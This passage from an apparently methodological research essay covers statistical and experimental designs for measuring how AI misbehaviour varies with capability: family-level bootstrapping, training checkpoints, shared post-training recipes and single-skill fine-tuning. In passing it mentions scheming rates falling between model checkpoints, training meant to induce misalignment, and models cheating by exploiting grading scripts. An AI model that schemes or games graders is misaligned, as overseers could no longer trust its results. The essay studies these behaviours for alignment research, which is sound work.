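independent models. With 24 models in six families of four and a correlation of 0.6, this is 24 / 2.8, or about 9. The interval is then nearly as wide as the one for the eight models in the information-sharing study.

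### Resampling by family

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in a slope by drawing many new samples from the data, with repetition allowed, and recalculating the slope for each one. When models are related, the researcher should draw whole families instead of single models. If the data contain ten families, each new sample has ten draws, and a family drawn twice counts as two families. After several thousand samples, the range covering the middle 95% of the slopes is the 95% interval.

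With only two developers, there are four equally likely samples: A twice, B twice, A then B, and B then A. Half give a slope of −0.5 and the other half +0.7, so the direction of the pooled trend is completely uncertain. If the researcher drew six models individually instead, only about 3% of samples would contain models from just one developer, so the positive slope would look much more secure than it is.

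Resampling by family needs more than a few families to be reliable. Even resampling individual models, which is simpler, can produce a very wide interval. When *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) resampled 17 models to estimate how much of the variation in one property of their internal activity comes from model family, the interval ran from 29% to 98%.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a related method, clustering their standard errors by model family. But a family label doesn't show how closely models are related. Linguists have the same problem when they compare languages, and *Computational Typology* (2025) warns that giving each language family its own baseline captures only part of the dependence. A distilled AI model can also belong to two families, with a base model from one company and a teacher from another. A researcher could therefore group the models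 by developer, by base model and by teacher in turn, and report all three intervals.

Reporting how many models or families show an effect also helps. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026), which tested 24 models on misleading sentences, does this because its models are not a random sample of language models. If each family's trend were equally likely to go up or down, all the trends would go the same way about 6% of the time with five families and about 3% with six.

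### Stronger designs

Statistical adjustment can't remove a confound that nobody has measured. Researchers can get closer to a causal answer by controlling more of what happens during training:

| Design | What it holds fixed | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one training run | Parameters, architecture, developer | The amount and mixture of text read so far, and changes in the learning rate |
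| One post-training recipe across sizes | Post-training data and method | Pretraining differences, distillation, and different responses to the same recipe |
| Different post-training on one base model | Pretraining and size | Changes in ability and propensity at the same time |
| Training in a single skill | The base model and most of its training | Effects on other skills, and habits learned from the examples |

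Pretraining checkpoints are best for studying capability, because later stages of training often target behavior directly. Such training alone could explain, for example, why scheming halved between two Opus 4 checkpoints. It would also help to compare a late checkpoint of a small model with an early checkpoint of a larger one that has the same benchmark score. If capability determines the behavior, the two should behave alike.

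Checkpoints can also show whether an apparent threshold is real. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models at several points during fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. Before fine-tuning, models needed about 1.3 × 10^22 operations of pretraining compute to do better than guessing on MMLU. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they needed about 5.6 × 10^20, 23 times less. A misbehavior that seems to appear at a certain level of compute might likewise appear at much lower compute in models more familiar with the test format.

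Hackenburg and colleagues used one post-training recipe across model sizes in their persuasion experiment, which revealed trends that were unclear among commercial models. When every model gets the same training data, researchers must still decide whether "the same recipe" also means the same learning rate. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for models above 10 billion parameters, and lowered it for several smaller models whose accuracy had dropped. As a check, they gave the newer models the best of five learning rates, and the difference from older models on MMLU stayed at about half a point. Studies of misalignment need a similar check, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that a lower learning rate can remove most of the misalignment.

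Comparing models post-trained differently from the same base model can separate a change in behavior from a change in capability, but the models may be closer in capability than they look. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning, which scored 27.07 points higher on average.

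Wang and Heckel then trained every model in the same way, first on a single problem with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. The gap almost disappeared, although versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. If two of these versions misbehaved at very different rates, a difference in mathematical ability probably wouldn't explain it.

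The preparation method can also affect the result. When Wang and Heckel used ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, accuracy on one mathematics benchmark varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. With their own method, which uses a single problem, accuracy varied by less than 1% depending on the problem.

Training a control copy of a model can help rule out lost ability as the cause of a change in behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compared copies of a model trained under similar conditions, some on data meant to cause misalignment and others on control data. On tests where a loss of ability could look like misalignment, the misalignment data raised the score by 0.261 on average, while the control data changed it by −0.023. Both kinds of training had similar effects on capability, so the content of the data explains the difference better than lost ability does. The comparison isolates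 the effect of the data but does not show how greater capability would affect behavior.

To study that, a researcher could train a model in just one skill. Jin and colleagues tried this with instruction-following, by fine-tuning four base models directly on a benchmark for it. These are the scores before and after, in percent:

| Base model | Instruction-following | Advanced mathematics | General reasoning |
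|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | 46 → 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | 54 → 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | 61 → 63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | 53 → 52 |

The training raised mathematics scores in the two Qwen models but not in Llama or Gemma. Jin and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that instruction-following contributes to mathematical ability, but the table supports this only for Qwen. They trained on the benchmark itself, so the large gains in instruction-following may come partly from practice on the test. They consider mathematical ability even harder to isolate, because training a model in mathematics often damages its other abilities.

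A study of misbehavior such as cheating could give two copies of one model the same amount of extra training. One copy would learn a skill that cheating requires, such as understanding grading scripts, and the other would learn an unrelated skill of similar difficulty. None of the training examples would show or reward cheating. If only the first copy cheated more afterwards, the new skill would be the likely cause, though the training might also have made that copy more inclined to look at grading scripts. Telling both copies where the script is and what it does would help separate these explanations.
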